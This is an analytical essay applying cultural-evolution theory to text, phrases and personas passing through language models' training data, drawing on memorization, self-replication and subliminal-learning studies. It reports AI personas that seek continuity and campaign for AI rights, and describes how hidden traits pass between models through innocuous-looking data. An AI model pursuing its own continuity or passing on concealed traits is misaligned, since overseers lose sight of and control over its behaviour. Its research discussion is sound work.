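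A phrase can go round the loop many times, but it can be hard to decide what counts as the same phrase. For example, "It's not just X, it's Y" is a template with two gaps, and anyone counting its copies has to decide whether to include "not merely X but Y". A habit of style, such as a preference for short paragraphs, shows only as a tendency across many texts. It is better to treat it as a trait of texts or models than as an individual that reproduces, just as height is a trait of people who reproduce.

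This choice between individuals and traits comes up throughout the study of culture. Following Godfrey-Smith, Abrantes sets out the options in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*. A population can consist of people, with songs and beliefs among their traits, or of the songs and beliefs themselves. It can also consist of groups of people, or of bundles of songs and beliefs. In the text loop, one could count models that have a habit or uses of a phrase, and a persona would be a bundle.

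Personas are easier to trace to their origins than most phrases. When a Llama model produces something recognizable as Sydney, the cause is very probably text by or about Sydney. Much of that text is journalism, and a news story about a chatbot differs in kind from the chatbot's persona. The persona might still reproduce through such stories, since parents and offspring can look quite different in biology too. A fern's spores grow into small, flat, often heart-shaped plants, and those produce the next fern. A persona might have a similar life cycle, appearing in conversations, then in articles about them, and then in a new model's conversations. But each of those small plants grows from one spore, while an article may draw on dozens of conversations and a model on thousands of articles.

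Ideas are the hardest to count, since people can express the same one in entirely different words. In *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, a summary of a 2014 meeting, Godfrey-Smith accepted a relaxed use of "meme" for cultural objects that keep recurring and that people produce and use without much understanding. Memes in this sense need not be replicators, or even copies, so an idea could be a meme without having reproduced. The anthropologist Dan Sperber devised a test for the separate question of whether similar outputs descend from one another.

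People who develop an idea together also tend to influence each other, so neither is the other's ancestor. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) describes one person suggesting a theory, a second drafting it, the first spotting a flaw and the second revising the theory in a talk. A user and a chatbot who work something out over a long conversation influence each other in the same way. Nettle notes that researchers can avoid this problem by counting performances of a song instead of singers, because a later performance can't influence an earlier one. Dated texts avoid the problem for the same reason.

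The model itself is the clearest reproducer on the list. Developers copy its weights exactly. They can also fine-tune one released model into many different ones, each with a known parent, and others can fine-tune those in turn. Training a model on another model's output, as SKT did for A.X K2, creates a looser kind of parentage.

Reproduction must also be able to increase numbers. Metamorphosis produces only one butterfly from each caterpillar, and Godfrey-Smith points out that when every parent has at most one offspring, parents can differ in fitness only if some have none, which shrinks the population. A company that retires each model when its successor arrives is closer to metamorphosis, whereas an open model with hundreds of fine-tuned versions multiplies. If the most popular model happened to use a phrase often, selection among models could still make that phrase common even though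 it hadn't helped make the model popular.

### Too many parents

Nettle says that selection needs discrete individuals with countable, one-way links from ancestor to descendant, and repeats Godfrey-Smith's warning that something with too many parents has no parents at all. A language model's reply is an extreme case, because millions of pages and people's scores in post-training all helped set the model's weights. Most of the pages had only a very slight effect.

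Critics raised a related problem with Darwin's theory in the nineteenth century, when most people thought inheritance blended the parents' traits. If a tall and a short parent always have a medium child, differences disappear before selection can act on them. *Model 8*, an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, includes a simulation of this with 1,000 individuals who start with different values of a trait. Each member of the next generation takes the average of five randomly chosen individuals from the previous one. The variance, a measure of how much individuals differ, soon falls to zero.

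Mistakes in copying can keep some variation going. If V is the variance in one generation, e is the variance that copying errors add, and n is the number of parents, then the next generation has variance

V′ = (V + e)/n

and the population settles at e/(n − 1). With five parents and e = 0.5, that is 0.125. With a million parents it would be about 0.0000005. The philosopher of biology Wimsatt noticed the same effect in models of selection between groups. When every group contributed to a single pool and all new groups came from that pool, blending was even faster than with two parents. A training corpus is also a pool.

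Chatbot replies vary a great deal because prompts differ and sampling is random, but this variation isn't inherited. All the replies of one model come from the same weights, so they are like siblings with the same parents. Heredity means that relatives resemble each other more than unrelated individuals do, and there are no unrelated replies here to compare them with. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, reports a similar argument by W. Ford Doolittle and S. Andrew Inkpen about holobionts, which are animals or plants together with all their microbes. The microbes come from so many sources that related holobionts may be no more alike than random ones.

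Some pages influence a reply more than others, which helps a little. Pages about beekeeping probably influence a reply about beekeeping more than pages about tax do, and on an obscure subject one page might be nearly the only source. Pages can also have more influence as part of a large, distinctive set, as the Jones Foods transcripts did.

Phrases largely avoid the problem because they don't blend. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas solved the same problem for Darwin's theory by showing that a cross between a white-flowered and a purple-flowered plant gives white or purple flowers and nothing in between. Suppose 40% of training texts contain a phrase, and the model learns this frequency accurately. About 40% of its comparable texts will then contain the whole phrase, and the rest won't contain it. The variance of a trait that is either present or absent is p(1 − p), where p is its frequency,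 so it stays at 0.24 and selection has as much variation to act on as before. Even a graded trait like formality need not blend completely, because a model that has learned from formal and casual pages can write either way.

A document consists of thousands of such choices, and the model makes them anew for each document. Each phrase may survive while the combination disappears. Sex also breaks up combinations of genes, but a child gets about half its genes from each parent, which is enough for it to resemble them. One training page among millions contributes far too little to a new document to create that kind of resemblance.

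Phrases still lack individual parents. Abrantes discusses two rules that people might follow when choosing how to behave. One is to imitate the most successful neighbor, which means copying one identifiable person. The other is to do whatever is most common. That choice depends on how many people behave that way, so no single earlier act is the parent of the new one. Godfrey-Smith argues that only the first rule can support Darwinian evolution among behaviors. Pretraining is closer to the second, since the more often a wording occurs in similar contexts, the more likely the model becomes to produce it.

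This is a problem for the ten-text example, which gave the texts with the phrase and the texts without it separate descendants. If all ten had trained one model, every new text would have descended from all of them. The arithmetic still works if fitness means the number of copies of a text that enter the corpus. With 1.5 copies of each text that has the phrase and 1 of each that doesn't, the phrase rises from 40% of the texts to 50% of the corpus, so the selection term is +10 percentage points. If the model then uses the phrase in 32.5% of the texts it writes, the transmission term is −17.5 points. Both terms have the same values as before, and nobody has to trace any reply to its parents. Selection then happens only when texts are copied into the corpus, which researchers could in principle observe.

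### Is the persona only a symptom?

In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas proposes a candidate that isn't in the table, the pattern of information behind a persona. The persona is only a symptom of this pattern, as a fever is a symptom of flu. The pattern resembles a virus more than a bacterium because it can't act by itself. A person under its influence is its host, not the parasite itself.

Such a pattern can be abstract and still reproduce. Dennett gives the example of a submarine's design that reaches an enemy. Investigators may discover which cities it passed through without knowing whether it traveled on paper, by radio or in a spy's memory. Godfrey-Smith accepted an equally indirect route in the case of the couple's computer-made child, so both views allow for a pattern that passes from a conversation to a forum post to a model's weights.

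Counting copies of Douglas's pattern is a bigger problem, because nobody has a way to detect it apart from the personas and texts that are supposed to be its effects. Doctors, by contrast, can find a virus in a patient who has no fever. Douglas offers a partial guide. Behavior that helps with transmission, such as seeking continuity or campaigning for AI rights, should stay much the same as the pattern spreads, while decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols should change more easily. One could then identify the pattern by the behavior that stays constant.

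Even so, parentage remains uncertain. Two models might both seek continuity because one influenced the other through the web, or because both learned from the same science fiction. Douglas suggests in a footnote that prions may be an even better comparison than viruses, because these patterns can arise spontaneously and then spread by reshaping what is already there. The comparison may well be accurate, but Godfrey-Smith found it very doubtful that prions reproduce, and descent is hard to establish when patterns can arise spontaneously. For now, the underlying pattern is a hypothesis about why certain personas recur, and researchers who want to measure reproduction will have to count personas or phrases.

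### Selection without individuals

Some philosophers think that evolution by natural selection doesn't require parents and offspring. Frédéric Bouchard argued that things can evolve this way just by lasting longer than others, as an aspen grove may do by growing for thousands of years. Papale objects that a population whose members only persist will eventually die out, probably before useful changes can accumulate.

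Papale's own version requires variation that affects fitness, together with "memory", meaning that the mix of types at one time correlates with the mix at an earlier time. These two conditions are enough for a minimal kind of natural selection. To produce adaptations, the population must also regenerate, maintaining or increasing its numbers through any process that makes new members. In an example from Mathieu Charbonneau, a machine synthesizes bacteria, exposes them to a harsh environment, records which types did well, and builds the next generation from its records. The population could adapt this way without reproduction, since no bacterium is the parent of any other.

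When developers train a model on text that people kept and shared, then use it to write more, the process is rather like this machine, with the weights as the record. By Papale's conditions, this loop could undergo natural selection even if no text had identifiable parents.

Memory alone is weak evidence of selection. Papale notes that it can exist without selection, for example under drift. A phrase that is equally common two years running shows memory, but its frequency could be steady because models keep producing it regardless of its earlier success. Showing selection would require evidence that success in one round, such as being shared, affected what models wrote in the next.

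*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) goes further and argues that cumulative selection doesn't require a population either. A single thing undergoes it if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and variation is slow enough not to destroy earlier gains. Arthur's example, adapted from Dawkins, is a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. At one guess a second, spinning all the wheels at random until they spelled a particular phrase would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stopped once its letter was right, the lock would reach the phrase in about ten minutes, without a population or offspring.

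Arthur counts the training of a neural network as another example, with the weights as the features. This would answer the commenter who denied that selection applies because an algorithm sets the weights, but the example fits Arthur's conditions poorly. Each training step uses a random batch of data but moves the weights in the direction that reduces error on that batch, so the direction is mostly not random. Arthur also denies that people learn French by cumulative selection, since they don't utter random gibberish until someone replies, and language models aren't trained that way either.

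Even where the conditions hold, Arthur doesn't call the process natural selection, a term reserved in the paper for populations that reproduce. Under Arthur's account, we could instead treat the whole text loop as one thing, with the frequency of a phrase as one of its features, much as Arthur treats the ratio of males to females in a population. Beads that fall through finer and finer meshes end up sorted by size, but Arthur doesn't count this as cumulative selection because no new kinds of bead appear. Developers who filter a fixed crawl of the web are likewise only sorting existing text. Their choices could accumulate into something new only if models wrote new variants of the text that passed the filter, and later filters acted on those variants.

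## How faithfully does text survive a passage through a model's weights?

In the ten-text example, the phrase declined despite its advantage because too few descendants of the texts containing it kept it. Whether a phrase spreads therefore depends heavily on how much of a text remains in the output of a model trained on it.

Researchers have mostly measured word-for-word recall, because of worries about copyright and privacy. Selection can work with less exact copying. If training on a page makes a model slightly more likely to use its wording, the model has inherited something from the page, even if it could never reproduce the page word for word.

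### Most pages leave only a trace

Training on a page changes the weights only slightly, and the model doesn't have room to store every page. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.06 bits per token of a 500-billion-token corpus. English needs roughly four bits per token even after very good compression, so the model could store at most one or two percent of its corpus, and only if it learned nothing else.

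In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), models trained on data without patterns, which they could predict only by memorizing, had a capacity that grew in proportion to their number of parameters. Models need repetition to fill that capacity. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Few web pages appear 100 times in a corpus, especially after developers remove duplicates.

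### Which passages come back word for word?

The usual test gives a model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether the 50 tokens it generates next match the original. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues established between 2019 and 2022 that repetition in the training data and model size both increase recall. In its review of this literature, *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the effect of repetition as the most widely corroborated result.

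Those early studies mostly examined models that had already been trained, which makes it hard to tell whether a model recalls a sentence because it appeared often in the training data or because it is easy to guess. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by training matched models with and without extra passages. They randomly chose which passages to insert and how often, from once to 256 times. Exact recall of Wikipedia passages began to show at 16 copies and not at 4. But at 4 copies, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens already assigned the passages a measurably higher probability than similar ones absent from its training data. A single copy was enough to raise the model's accuracy on three of the inserted sets of test questions.

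The model with 8 billion parameters needed fewer copies to memorize a passage than the one with 1 billion. The same number of copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. The effect depends on a passage's share of the corpus, so a text that stays on the same few hundred pages becomes less likely to be memorized as corpora grow. The final model didn't reproduce passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it reproduced those from the last quarter better than passages spread over the whole run. It reproduced passages from famous books hardly more often than passages from obscure ones when the number of copies was the same.

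A model is less likely to reproduce a long passage exactly than a short one, because each token is another chance for error. If it gets each token right with 99% probability, it reproduces 10 tokens without error 90% of the time, 50 tokens 61% of the time, and 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that recall of a repeated passage was much stronger near the beginning than at randomly chosen places.

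*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) tested the open OLMo 2 models on Wikipedia, with continuations of 10 and 50 tokens. It counted a passage as memorized only if the model assigned it a higher probability than nearly all passages from a control group. By that standard, the models had memorized more of the 50-token continuations than of the 10-token ones. Short text is still more likely to return, but it is harder to show that it was inherited. A model can guess many 10-token endings it has never seen, but rarely 50-token ones, so a short match is poor evidence of memory.

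Newer models also reproduce long passages less often. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found lower rates for Google's Gemma 3 models than for all their predecessors, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same trend. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model whose training strictly limits the influence of any single example, and the usual test, run on about a million samples, detected no memorization. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained with some tokens left out of the training signal, which showed no word-for-word recall even of passages it had seen 128 times. So the fidelity of copying varies among language models, and developers can lower it. But these methods target long passages and don't stop a model from learning that people often write "delve".

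Near-copies are more relevant to evolution than exact copies because they supply variation. Including continuations that were close but not identical raised Gemma 3's measured copying rate roughly 24-fold on average.

All these tests give the model the beginning of the passage, which people rarely do in ordinary use. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) measured how much of the model's replies to everyday requests also appeared on the public web. Replies routinely contained snippets found there, and in extreme cases nearly 100% of a reply matched existing text, often because the model had joined snippets from several sources. The study used the web as a stand-in because the training data wasn't available to inspect, so a match doesn't prove that the model got the words from the matching text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites evidence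 that models can sometimes complete a text word for word without having seen that exact text in training.

### How much fidelity does selection need?

The biologist George C. Williams proposed in 1966 that hereditary information counts as a gene in the evolutionary sense if selection for or against it is "equal to several or many times its rate of endogenous change" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Endogenous change comes from the copying itself. The rule doesn't mention DNA, so it can apply to text.

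The phrase in the ten-text example fails this test. Texts with the phrase had a 50% advantage, which is not several times the 40% rate at which their descendants lost the phrase. If only 5% had lost it, the phrase would have passed easily.

Williams's rule treats the information as a single piece. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how the limit depends on length. Suppose a sequence has L units and copying gets each one right with probability q. The whole sequence then comes through intact with probability q^L. If the intact sequence leaves σ times as many descendants as the faulty versions do, it can persist only if σq^L is greater than 1. For values of q close to 1, that gives

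L < ln σ / (1 − q)

With 99% fidelity per word (q = 0.99) and a twofold advantage (σ = 2), selection can maintain a text of up to about 69 words, since ln σ / (1 − q) = 0.693 / 0.01. In longer texts, errors build up faster than selection can remove them, which is called an error catastrophe. The table gives the approximate limit, in words, for other values of q and σ.

| Fidelity per word | 10% advantage | Twofold advantage | Tenfold advantage |
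|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 6 | 23 |
| 99% | 9 | 69 | 230 |
| 99.9% | 95 | 693 | 2,302 |

More accurate copying does more than greater popularity to increase the length of text that selection can preserve. Raising a text's advantage from twofold to tenfold allows it to be about three times as long, while cutting the error rate to a tenth allows ten times the length. At 90% fidelity, selection can't preserve even a single word in a variant with a 10% advantage.

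Eigen's formula assumes that any error removes the sequence's whole advantage, but most text keeps at least some of its advantage after an error. People will still share a recipe after half its words are replaced with synonyms, so L should count only the words that the text's success depends on. The formula also assumes that errors occur independently, but a model that gets one word wrong often writes something different from there on. The figure of 69 words is therefore better as a guide to how length, fidelity and advantage trade off than as a prediction about any particular post.

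Dan Sperber thought that culture falls far short of this standard, because a gene might mutate once in a million copies, whereas people change a story every time they tell it. Gil-White (2008), in *Let the meme be (a meme)*, accepts that ideas mutate every time they are passed on but denies that this rules out selection. If everyone in a tennis club tries to copy the best serve and nobody quite manages it, the average serve will still stay close to the original as long as the errors are small and fall evenly on both sides. A few serves will turn out better than the original by accident, and people will copy those next. Improvement would stop if everyone copied perfectly, if the errors were so large that the copies no longer resembled the original, or if the errors leaned too strongly away from good serves.

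Gil-White's argument works for traits that come in degrees, such as a warm tone, which can survive many slightly wrong copies. A single error breaks a web address, so Eigen's limit is the relevant one for exact wording. Also, in the tennis example everyone copies the single best player, whereas pretraining favors whatever is common, so the best serve would have extra influence only if the corpus contained more copies of it.

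### A string that trains its own copier

For real text, nobody knows σ or q. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) measured copying in a much simpler loop. A string trains a very small language model, the model writes the string out again, and the new version trains the next model. Hintze sampled 20 offspring in each of three successive generations, and 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies of their parent. The string is 1,791 characters long, so if the errors were independent, the models copied about 99.98% of characters correctly.

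The string was a computer program, and every error in these three generations was fatal to it. To test whether errors could be inherited, Hintze used a second string with extra text that had no function. In one of its offspring, "ever" had become "evs.", which did no harm. All 20 of that offspring's children had the same error, and so did all 20 children of one of those. This satisfies Lewontin's heredity condition, and only a set of weights carried the variation from one string to the next.

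Selection also improved copying accuracy. Hintze started another population with a string that copied itself badly, so that only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact. After 16 generations, 92% were exact, mainly because two mutations had spread through the whole population. Errors accumulated in material that didn't help the string reproduce. In a separate lineage, which carried 100 questions with their answers, 26 of them had errors after 300 steps, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly.

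Each of the first models in the experiment trained on one string and almost nothing else, repeating it until the model had nearly memorized it. The experiment shows that text can evolve by passing through weights, but under much better conditions than a web page ever gets. A model trained on a large corpus sees each page among a great many others and repeats it far less.

Hintze also tried a setup closer to real training, in which a new model learned from text generated by a parent model, Alibaba's small pretrained Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The string also appeared in the new model's training data at regular intervals. After about a billion tokens, most of the strings the new model generated were working copies, and many were exact. Much less of the parent's knowledge carried over. After 2 billion tokens, the new model had only about a third of its parent's margin over guessing on seven standard tests.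 The best-fitting curve levels off at about 41%, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so more training might have closed more of the gap.

The child agreed with its parent most on text that resembled the parent's unprompted writing, and it retained more of the facts for which the parent's confidence was highest. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. The difference in how well the string and the knowledge survived fits the results from *Hubble*, because the string appeared many times in the child's training text, while a given fact might appear rarely or never in what the parent wrote.

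### Traits that the text doesn't mention

A model can also inherit a trait from text that shows no sign of it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

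The effect is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that favored cats to train another copy of the same model. The copy named cats as its favorite in 67.7% of answers, up from 2.0% before training. Students of four other sizes from the Qwen family hardly changed.

Feng and colleagues review several proposed explanations, one of which is that a model's weights link unrelated words. Making "owl" more probable also makes certain numbers more probable, so when a copy of the model learns to write those numbers, "owl" becomes more probable too. A different model would have different accidental links, so training it on the same numbers would do little to make "owl" more probable.

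A trait can pass between models that don't share a starting point. Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterwards.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training,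 and in 0.9% when given a different one.

Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning passes on the preference if there is enough data. With about 26,000 number sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, against 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA add-on. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference. So the effect doesn't seem to be an "artifact", but its dependence on context is a weakness in a channel of inheritance.

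The student doesn't always get the right trait either. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found that a teacher that loved tigers could produce a student that preferred lions, and one that loved dolphins could produce a student that preferred whales. With 1,000 examples, the intended animal ranked first for only 2 of 16 animals. With 40,000, it ranked first for 14. Adding new examples worked better than repeating the same ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that students often pick up traits similar to the teacher's. These changes are mutations of a sort, but they tend to resemble the original trait and become rarer as the amount of text grows.

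These conditions suit the internal route much better than the public one. A developer can fine-tune one copy of a model on text from another copy, so both start from the same weights. Pretraining a new model usually begins from random weights, and the web contains text from many different models as well as from people. Natural language can carry hidden preferences between model families more easily than numbers can, though apparently because it contains faint clues to them. In one dataset meant to hide a preference for Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 examples.

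Selection is also less able to act on traits inherited this way, because readers can't see the love of cats behind a list of numbers and so can't share the list for that reason. A hidden trait could still spread, as "tapestry" did on the recipe site, if developers trained many successors on the output of a model that was popular for some other reason.

### What gets through best

Stock phrases are more likely to survive than longer texts. If a model reproduces each word correctly 99% of the time, a five-word phrase comes through intact 95% of the time and a 500-word post less than 1% of the time. A stock phrase also occurs on many different pages, so it survives when developers remove duplicates from the training data. And because it fits into replies on almost any subject, the model can produce it without being prompted with the beginning of a particular document.

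These experiments measured recall, knowledge and preferences, so their evidence on habits of style is less direct. But a habit such as writing in short paragraphs shows up throughout a text, so a corpus with a lot of text from one model contains an enormous number of independent examples of it. Hintze's child model resembled its parent most closely on the parent's typical writing, as one would expect if style passes on well. Post-training can still change a habit, so users may never see it even if pretraining passes it on well.

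Facts and personas can survive even when their wording doesn't. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many different paraphrases of made-up biographies instead of exact duplicates, and the models could still supply the facts. When the question gave only the person's name and the number of repetitions was high, the larger model did better after training on paraphrases than on exact copies. A model could likewise learn a persona better when thousands of people describe it in their own words.

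Single documents survive poorly, as does anything that depends on a long exact sequence or a rarely mentioned fact. An essay that appears once on the web changes the weights slightly, and the model has practically no chance of reproducing it, though it might reproduce the essay's argument if enough other people restate it.

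## Do similar outputs descend from one another, or do models produce them independently?

In experiments on copying, researchers put a text into the training data themselves, so they know where the copies came from. Outside the laboratory, people usually see only that two models write alike. One model may have learned a habit from the other's output. Alternatively, both may already have had the tendency from training on much the same human writing, and a slight cue brought it out. These two cases can look exactly alike, but only the first involves descent, which selection requires.

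People who study human culture have argued about this problem for decades. Aunger's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a 2000 book on memes, lists the standard explanations for why people in a group hold similar beliefs: they learned from each other, they share built-in ideas through their genes, or each drew the same lesson from similar surroundings. Each explanation has a rough counterpart in language models. A model can pick up a habit from another model's text, get it from human writing that both trained on, or acquire it in post-training because the people scoring both models' answers have similar preferences.

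### Sperber's conditions

The same book contains Dan Sperber's chapter *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), which sets three conditions for calling one thing a replica of another. The earlier thing must help cause the later one, the two must be alike in relevant ways, and the later one must get the information that makes them alike from the earlier one. The last condition, which Aunger calls inheritance, is the problematic one.

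Sperber's example is laughter. When one person in a room starts laughing, others often join in. The first laugh causes the later ones, which resemble it, but nobody learned how to laugh by hearing it. They already could, and the sound only prompted them to. By contrast, a child who learns to tie a shoelace by watching someone does get the knot from that person.

Whether similar outputs descend from one another matters for natural selection. Lewontin's conditions leave open why offspring resemble their parents, but the resemblance has to extend to the ways in which parents differ from each other. Suppose someone has a wheezing laugh that sets off more laughter than most. The people who join in laugh in their own ordinary ways, so the wheezing laugh has many "offspring", but none of them wheeze. In the Price equation, the selection term for wheezing is positive and the transmission term cancels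 it.

Suppose a chatbot takes on a persona with a name, a motto and a wish to be remembered. The user writes a 50-word prompt and pastes it into another company's model, which answers as a similar persona. If the persona doesn't appear without the prompt, the prompt is a cause, and anyone can compare the two personas to see how similar they are. Whether the second persona inherited a feature has to be checked for each feature separately. If the prompt includes the name and the motto, the new persona got them from there. A wish to be remembered came from the second model's weights if nothing in the prompt hints at it.

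The shortness of the prompt doesn't settle whether one output descends from another. Picking one character out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, which five tokens of ordinary English can carry. A prompt could determine which character appears while the weights supply nearly everything about how it behaves. *Replicate After Reading* (Boudry, 2018) distinguishes between extracting information from a source and having the source evoke information the receiver already holds, and applies the distinction at different levels of detail. In these terms, the second model extracts the choice of character from the prompt, and the prompt evokes the rest. Boudry accepts much of Sperber's criticism but still thinks the idea of cultural replication is valid and useful.

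The comparison with laughter also fails in one respect, because people don't learn to laugh from other people's laughs, whereas a model may well have learned a persona from text by or about earlier models, as Llama models probably learned Sydney's persona. Even when a prompt only triggers a persona, that persona can descend, through training, from someone else's conversation years earlier.

### Attraction

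Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, use Cinderella to illustrate Sperber's explanation of why culture stays as stable as it does even though people copy badly. Hardly anyone retells the story word for word. Storytellers rebuild it each time, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother remain because they are easy to remember or to put back.

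Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, call a form that different versions tend to turn into an attractor. For example, a student taking notes in a lecture will usually correct the lecturer's spelling mistakes, so the wrong spelling gives rise to the right one. Children learning the word "red" settle on much the same central shade whichever samples they see, because human color vision makes that shade stand out. No shade of indigo stands out in this way, so people's ideas of "indigo" vary more. Calling a form an attractor doesn't explain why versions converge on it; the explanation has to come from causes such as color vision or, for a language model, its corpus and post-training.

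Their account can be put into numbers with an invented example. People in a community pronounce the borrowed word "data" as either "dar-ta" or "day-ta", and each use leads to further uses at the next step.

| | Later uses of "dar-ta" | Later uses of "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

The two pronunciations, "dar-ta" and "day-ta", each lead to equally many later uses of themselves. But people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta", which fits English better, and the reverse is rare. If there are r uses of "day-ta" for every "dar-ta", the ratio at the next step is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 0.1r). The ratio stops changing when r² = 40, or r ≈ 6.3, at which point 86% of speakers' uses are "day-ta". In the simulation, "day-ta" started at one use in a thousand and had reached that level after 40 steps. Someone who counted every later use as offspring would find "dar-ta"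 fitter, by 9 to 5.1, even as its share of uses fell.

When the numbers for switching are close to zero, only ordinary selection remains, and the variant that produces more of its own kind becomes more common. Claidière and colleagues therefore treat selection as a special case of attraction. They accept that it occurs, as in the spread of word sounds, but see no evidence that culture in general works that way. They think how much selection contributed to a given change has to be worked out case by case.

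The ten-text example shows how much independent production could matter for model-generated text. A 50% advantage raised the phrase's long-run share from about 11% of texts to 20%. If models produced the phrase unprompted in 30% of cases instead of 5%, its long-run share would be 43% even without an advantage.

Sperber's theory may fit pretraining less well than it fits people, though. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, defends the theory by arguing that people pass on culture mainly through means such as argument, communication and trust, which may not function to reproduce anything faithfully. Pretraining, however, does train a model to imitate text, token by token. I expect rebuilding to play a larger part when a chatbot answers a pasted message, because it is supposed to respond to the message.

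Acerbi and Mesoudi object that the 2014 definition is too broad, because it counts any change with a direction as "attraction". They prefer to use the word for cases like Cinderella, where people transform what they pass on. They put baby names, which parents choose from an existing stock and copy exactly, at the other end of a continuum. Unlike transformation, selection can only act on variants that already exist, so if models start writing a phrase that nobody's text contains, selection among texts can't be the reason.

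### Can selection still decide the outcome?

In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted for the sake of argument that attraction is strong and copying is poor, but showed that selection could still determine the result. In their example, beliefs about the moon range from 0 (a conscious being with moods) to 1 (a big rock). The same model could describe what chatbots write about themselves, with 0 for "I am only a tool" and 1 for "I am a conscious being".

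Suppose versions start out spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each reproduction moves a version above 0.6 halfway to 1 and a version below 0.6 halfway to 0. A version at 0.7 becomes 0.85, then 0.925, then about 0.96. A version at 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.125, then about 0.06. After five rounds, every version is within 0.02 of one end or the other. Copying is now accurate in effect, because a version already at one of these ends, or attractors, is reproduced unchanged.

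About 40% of versions end up near 1. If people are also 5% more likely to copy these than the ones near 0, the advantage hardly matters in the first few rounds, when attraction causes most of the change. Once the versions have settled near 0 or 1, attraction has no further effect, but the advantage keeps adding up. The "conscious" version passes half the population after about 9 rounds, reaches 88% after 50, and eventually takes over. Attraction reduces a continuous range to two forms, and weak selection determines which one spreads. Henrich and Boyd's simulation, with the same settings and 200 individuals, followed this pattern closely on average, although in smaller populations or with a weaker advantage, the population could end up near 0 by chance.

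Gabora finds the moon example psychologically unrealistic, since nobody believes that the moon's color is 23% due to its emotions. Gabora adds that people's ideas usually become more complex with time, not simpler. The first objection applies less to chatbots, which write many hedged, in-between statements about their own consciousness.

Claidière and Sperber raise a more serious objection in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution* (2007). In Henrich and Boyd's model, a version always moves towards the nearer attractor and can never leave it. Claidière and Sperber treat attraction as probabilistic, and argue that selection and attraction then both affect the final outcome. Suppose, for example, that in each round 10% of the texts based on the "conscious" version come out as the "tool" version, and 2% of those based on the "tool" version come out as the "conscious" version. The table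 gives the final share of the "conscious" version if it starts at 40%.

| Advantage of the "conscious" version | No switching | With switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 17% |
| 5% | 100% | 23% |
| Twofold | 100% | 80% |

With switching, a 5% advantage still has a small effect. Henrich and Boyd are right that strong attraction doesn't rule out selection, but their stronger result depends on versions not switching. Researchers could measure a model's switching rate by showing it one version many times and counting how often it writes the other.

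Henrich and Boyd also describe how a population can stay stable when individuals copy badly. Suppose learners misread each example 20% of the time, but look at ten examples and adopt whatever seems most common. The error for the population as a whole is then only about 2% when nearly everyone agrees, because the learners exaggerate the majority. A model that had learned to use a phrase in 70% of cases, and used it at exactly that rate, wouldn't exaggerate the majority. It would if it were set to favor its most likely tokens beyond their learned probabilities, which is a common setting. Common phrases would then survive a good deal of bad copying, and rare ones would tend to disappear.

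Gradual improvement is harder to get than stability. In Henrich and Boyd's last model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person and usually does a bit worse. Average skill rises only if the number of learners N is large enough:

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

Here α is how far the typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how widely the copies vary. If α is 5 times β, it takes about 83 learners, and if α is 10 times β, about 12,400. As in Gil-White's tennis club, varied mistakes help. A model that distorts every text in the same direction has a large α and a small β, so even many copies may include no improvement.

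### Passing a story from model to model

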